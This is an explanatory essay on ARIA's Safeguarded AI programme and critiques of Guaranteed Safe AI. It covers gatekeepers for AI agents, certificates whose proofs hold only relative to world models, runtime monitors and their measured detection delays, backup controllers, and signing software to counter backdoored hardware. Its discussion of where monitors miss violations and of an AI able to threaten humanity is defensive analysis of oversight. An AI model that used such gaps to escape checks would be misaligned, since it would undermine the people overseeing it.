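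ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) sets out the original plan. Researchers would use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits, for example when they balance an electricity grid or optimise clinical trials. According to Ammann, the programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

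In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to pay a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably not have found an applicant worth choosing. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for the team to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

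ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He argued that results come faster in information technology, and that the need is urgent because AI gives more people the means for sophisticated attacks. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software components had withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter.

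In the 2026 thesis, Ammann still supports neural certificates. She doubts that anyone can find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and proposes training a certificate instead. She lists a 2021 paper on neural Lyapunov functions by Abate and three colleagues among the works that inform the programme. ARIA also helped fund both 2026 papers on supermartingale certificates that Abate co-wrote.

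Ammann argues for these certificates on the grounds that checking one takes far less work than finding it. In the 2023 benchmarks, however, the solver used most of the time and the learner very little, which is a reason for caution. Some of the solver's time went to rejecting bad candidates, which is part of the search, but the final check needs the same solver. Checking is reliably easy only if the solver also records its reasoning in steps that a simple program can follow. The thesis includes such records among the kinds of evidence to be supported.

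A critic could fairly conclude that the political half of the original plan is in trouble. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA adds that events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. This supports Dickson's worry about timing, since powerful general models reached the public before gatekeepers did.

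The critic could also point out that a verified firewall is close to what Dickson thought formal verification could achieve, which was more reliable code in the systems that run power plants and water treatment. It is much further from a guarantee about an AI system acting in the physical world. The cancelled funding round was for Abate's own field.

ARIA attributes the change to urgency and the pace of AI, reports no technical failure, and let the first round of cyber-physical projects run to completion. The change therefore does not show that certificates for physical systems have failed. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later targets in the thesis, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

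## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

Abate and colleagues' conditions for a certificate refer only to the modelled process, not to measurements of a machine. Abate writes that the solver's queries "leverage the full knowledge of the models". Critics ask how useful a proof is when that knowledge is wrong.

### A proof about software and a landing on Mars

Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and his main example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On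 those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail even if the software were perfect.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, so he would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why. Dietterich demands that modellers measure their own ignorance perfectly. This demand goes further because it also applies to modellers who allow for their own errors.

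### When the noise exceeds the limit

The guarantee for the machine that halves its deviation x at each step depends on the limit placed on the noise. The model limits the noise to 0.1, and on that assumption x settles between −1 and 1 with probability 1. If the real noise is spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion is false for the real machine. From any point in the band, four noise values in a row above 0.58 push x above 1. Each such value has a chance of 1 in 60, so a run of four is rare, but over an unlimited time it happens again and again. The machine therefore keeps leaving the band, and the probability that it settles there for good is 0.

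The co-authors reply by assuming less. If the model allows any noise up to 0.45 in size, in any pattern, even one an opponent chooses, then after t steps x is within 0.9 of 100/2^t. It therefore never falls below −0.9, and it is in the band for good after at most ten steps instead of seven. Any noise limit below 0.5 works, because half of a number in the band plus noise of less than 0.5 gives another number in the band. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. It includes everything the real system can do, so what is true of the model is also true of the system.

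Ammann makes the same point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, using a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. The model can be right without being exact. She uses this to answer another of Dickson's objections, that nobody can collect enough data about the starting state. He cites a Google project that mapped one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that only exact predictions require an exact starting state. The proof for the halving machine, for instance, holds for any starting value between 0 and 100.

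A model can also allow for too much noise. If engineers set the limit at 0.6, no proof exists, even if the real noise never exceeds 0.1. They need a limit below 0.5 but above any noise the machine will encounter.

### Who establishes the 0.5

Physics sometimes supplies such a limit, since a heater cannot deliver more than its maximum power. Otherwise engineers rely on measurements, and a thousand readings below 0.4 do not rule out a later one of 0.7. The proof also depends on the factor 0.5, the share of the deviation that remains after each step. If a valve wears until that share is 95%, noise of 0.1 is enough to drive x out of the band repeatedly. Allowing for more noise while still assuming a factor of 0.5 would not protect against this.

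Dietterich has a point here. Modellers need only an upper limit on their uncertainty, not perfect knowledge of it, but in an open world, setting even that limit requires someone to have thought of everything that matters.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and tight enough to prove anything useful. Another commenter asks how to over-approximate human psychology. A reader suggests assuming that people are safe from any manipulative message shorter than N bits, but admits that nobody knows a good value for N. Ammann's own example of successful modelling also falls short of soundness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, modelling the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but Ammann notes that the springs' error has no certified limit.

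Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing people by a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them. This is reasonable for a car that must avoid pedestrians, because there is a limit to how fast people can walk, but there is no comparable limit to what a persuasive text may lead someone to do.

They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this shows sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weak because a plan needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every possible route. The AI's model might also exist only in weights that nobody can read. Their other argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. This is an advantage because outsiders can challenge a written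 limit of 0.5, but the limit could still be wrong.

Imperfect models have nevertheless made engineering much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Dickson accepts that models yield useful estimates but objects to calling those estimates guarantees.

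### Letting measurements set the limits

Abate has worked on two ways of replacing an engineer's guess with data. One still divides the state space into cells but gives each probability of moving between cells as an interval. In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), Badings, Abate and colleagues calculate these intervals from samples of noise with an unknown distribution. The intervals contain the true probabilities with a confidence that the user chooses, and when they do, a guarantee for the finite model also holds for the original system.

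Suppose we estimate from samples that a drone has a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of hitting something in each step. The verifier assumes the worst value, so over ten steps the risk is at most 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%. More samples narrow the interval and usually lower the bound. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) describes an application to a drone that must reach a goal safely through turbulence. The distribution of the noise may be unknown, but it must not change over time, so a bound computed from samples taken on a calm day isn't guaranteed to hold in a storm.

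Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural certificate on recorded runs of a system, without using its equations. The statistics are simplest for a certificate that engineers fix in advance. Suppose they then record 1,375 independent runs and find no violation of its conditions. If the true violation rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing none would be at most 0.99^1375, just under one in a million. The engineers can therefore say with confidence 1 − 10^-6 that fewer than 1% of future runs will violate the conditions. The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the rate, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 13.8 million clean runs.

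This calculation fails if the engineers train the certificate on the same runs. Training adjusts the network until those runs show no violation, so even a bad certificate may pass. Rickard and colleagues therefore use a different bound. They identify a subset of the runs from which the same training procedure would produce the same certificate. If the subset is small, most of the runs did not affect the certificate and serve almost as a fresh test.

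The new bound can be well above the actual risk. In a test with two state variables and 1,000 runs, the bound for a safety certificate put the risk of a violation at 4.4%, while a direct check of whether the runs were safe gave 1.1%. Fresh runs showed no violations. When the researchers enlarged the unsafe region so that some runs entered it, the bound rose to 38.7%, although only about 1.3% of runs were unsafe. For a small motor, a rival method supported the stronger statement that the system is always safe, but it needed 257,149 samples and prior knowledge of how sharply the system can react to a change of state.

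Rickard and colleagues' bounds all assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the runs in later use. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize ordinary testing for relying on the same assumption. They give the example of a self-driving car that could cover a million miles safely, then become less safe once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A certificate based on samples no longer depends on correct equations, but like testing, it depends on the future resembling the sample. That assumption is fair for a heater in a factory but poor for a machine that strangers are trying to break.

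### What a small probability leaves open

Even a correct bound can reassure people too much. Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of failure is at most 0.1%, but the model has a 2% chance of being invalid. In the worst case an invalid model means failure, so the overall bound is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Lowering the proven risk to 0.001% would only reduce the overall bound to about 2.0%. Beyond a certain point, it is better to work on the model than on the proof.

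Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps with ε at 0.01%, that is about 90%. Modellers can use the formula to account for their doubts about the model, but they have to supply ε themselves, and Dietterich's objection applies to that number.

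Small risks also add up. A thousand independent runs, each with a 0.1% risk of failure, have about a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999^1000). If machines share a wrong model, their failures are not independent, and many machines may fail together.

A bound on the probability of failure does not measure how bad the failure will be. If a specification forbids all collisions, a scratched bumper and a fatal crash count the same. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which limit how often harms of each size may occur per year. Developers could then prove a separate bound for each size, but they have the least data on the rarest and worst harms.

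### Grades of guarantee

Ammann accuses Dickson of offering a false choice between complete certainty and estimates. A proof may establish a fact, such as that two subsystems never operate at the same time, or a sound upper limit on a probability. A weaker proof shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran for long enough. Until then, the estimate may miss a whole type of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a sound result with a proof short enough for people to read), and want at least level 8 for strong guarantees.

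She is right that useful guarantees exist between the extremes. But the grades measure how well the verifier does its job, and even a level 10 proof holds only relative to the world model. The grades do not resolve Dickson's point about symbols.

### Short horizons and a backup controller

Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann regards how long they can last as an open question, but argues that short periods can be enough. Operators could approve a system for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot simply stop and therefore need a trustworthy backup.

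Ammann describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one that does the normal work and a simpler backup. The verifier needs to look only two steps ahead, and it checks only that the backup could still bring the system back to safety. If the advanced controller is about to take the system out of the region from which recovery is possible, the backup takes over at the next step. The design therefore doesn't require a proof that the advanced controller is safe for the whole run.

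The recoverable region still comes from a model. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but 100 metres if ice reduces this to 2. A verifier that assumes a dry road will hand control to the backup too late on an icy one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a model with weaker assumptions, which here means planning for ice. The car then keeps a longer distance and drives more slowly, but the guarantee still holds on ice. This is the best of the replies for machines that have a safe state to return to, but it offers little where an action cannot be undone, such as releasing a pathogen.

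### Whether a monitor notices in time

The co-authors also rely on runtime monitors, programs that compare observations with the model during operation and trigger a fallback when the two don't match. Hatfield-Dodds calls this an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if one believed in the guarantee. This is unfair because the proof shows what follows from the assumptions, while the monitor checks whether they still hold. His remark does show that advocates do not rely on the proof alone.

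For the halving machine, a monitor can calculate the noise after each step as x(t+1) − 0.5·x(t) and raise an alarm if its size exceeds 0.5. If the real noise is spread evenly up to 0.6, the alarm is raised in one step out of six on average. Once x is in the band, it can leave only in a step whose noise exceeds 0.5, so the alarm never comes later than the first exit. But it may come in the same step, too late for the backup to prevent the exit.

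A supermartingale certificate is harder to monitor, because W has to fall only on average and a single rise may be due to chance. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) present the first method for this in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. Abate was not involved, though Giacobbe often writes with him. Their monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets at each step that W will change by more than the certificate allows. While the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the wealth in expectation, so the wealth is also a supermartingale. If the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

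One of their examples is a robot that climbs a hill and, if the model is right, slips back on a quarter of its steps. With a constant stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot really slips half the time, the wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps. Smaller errors take much longer to find, and a violation half as strong requires four times as many observations to guarantee the same chance of detection.

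Giacobbe and colleagues tried several monitors on systems that they had altered after certification. The table gives the results of the one that gives most weight to observations from nearby states:

| Change to the system | Alarms in 50 runs | Median delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | none |
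| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% loss of control input | 16 | fewer than half detected |
| Linear controller, 20% loss of control input | 50 | 2,264 |

Whether these delays are acceptable depends on the speed of the system. At one reading a minute, 732 observations take about twelve hours, which may be soon enough for a building's heating. At 100 readings a second, 2,264 observations take about 23 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels more than 600 metres. The 5% loss violated the certificate at every observation, yet each monitor missed it in more than half the runs. A loss that small may do little harm, but the proof no longer applies, and in most runs the operators would not know.

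Monitors of this kind guarantee the false-alarm rate, but they guarantee detection only for violations that last long enough. They suit slow systems that drift away from their models, but cannot replace a backup controller that can handle a sudden change.

### Whether the proof describes this machine

Dickson's last objection would apply even if the model were perfect. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser does not know whether the machine they received matches the one in the proof. It may contain a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor, and an inspector might have to take it apart to rule these out. The user of an online chatbot cannot even see the machine it runs on. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspection, and that leading AI companies are unlikely to grant the necessary access to their hardware and source code.

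Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication in response. In a typical scheme, a chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. The user compares the fingerprint with the one in the proof, and the two will differ if even a single character of the software has been changed. This works over a network, so it can answer much of Dickson's objection about chatbots, at least if the company agrees to install such chips.

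The user must then trust the chip, as Ammann acknowledges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose sensors and processors that provably erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them, so that the machine could no longer produce a valid signature. The proof that the keys are erased would itself depend on a model of the hardware and of what an attacker can do to it.

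A signature also covers only the software. It would not show that a valve has worn so much that each step leaves 95% of the deviation, so somebody still has to inspect the valve. Dickson treats the need for inspection as a serious limitation. It is one when AI companies refuse access, but regular inspection is already part of the cost of running aircraft and power stations.
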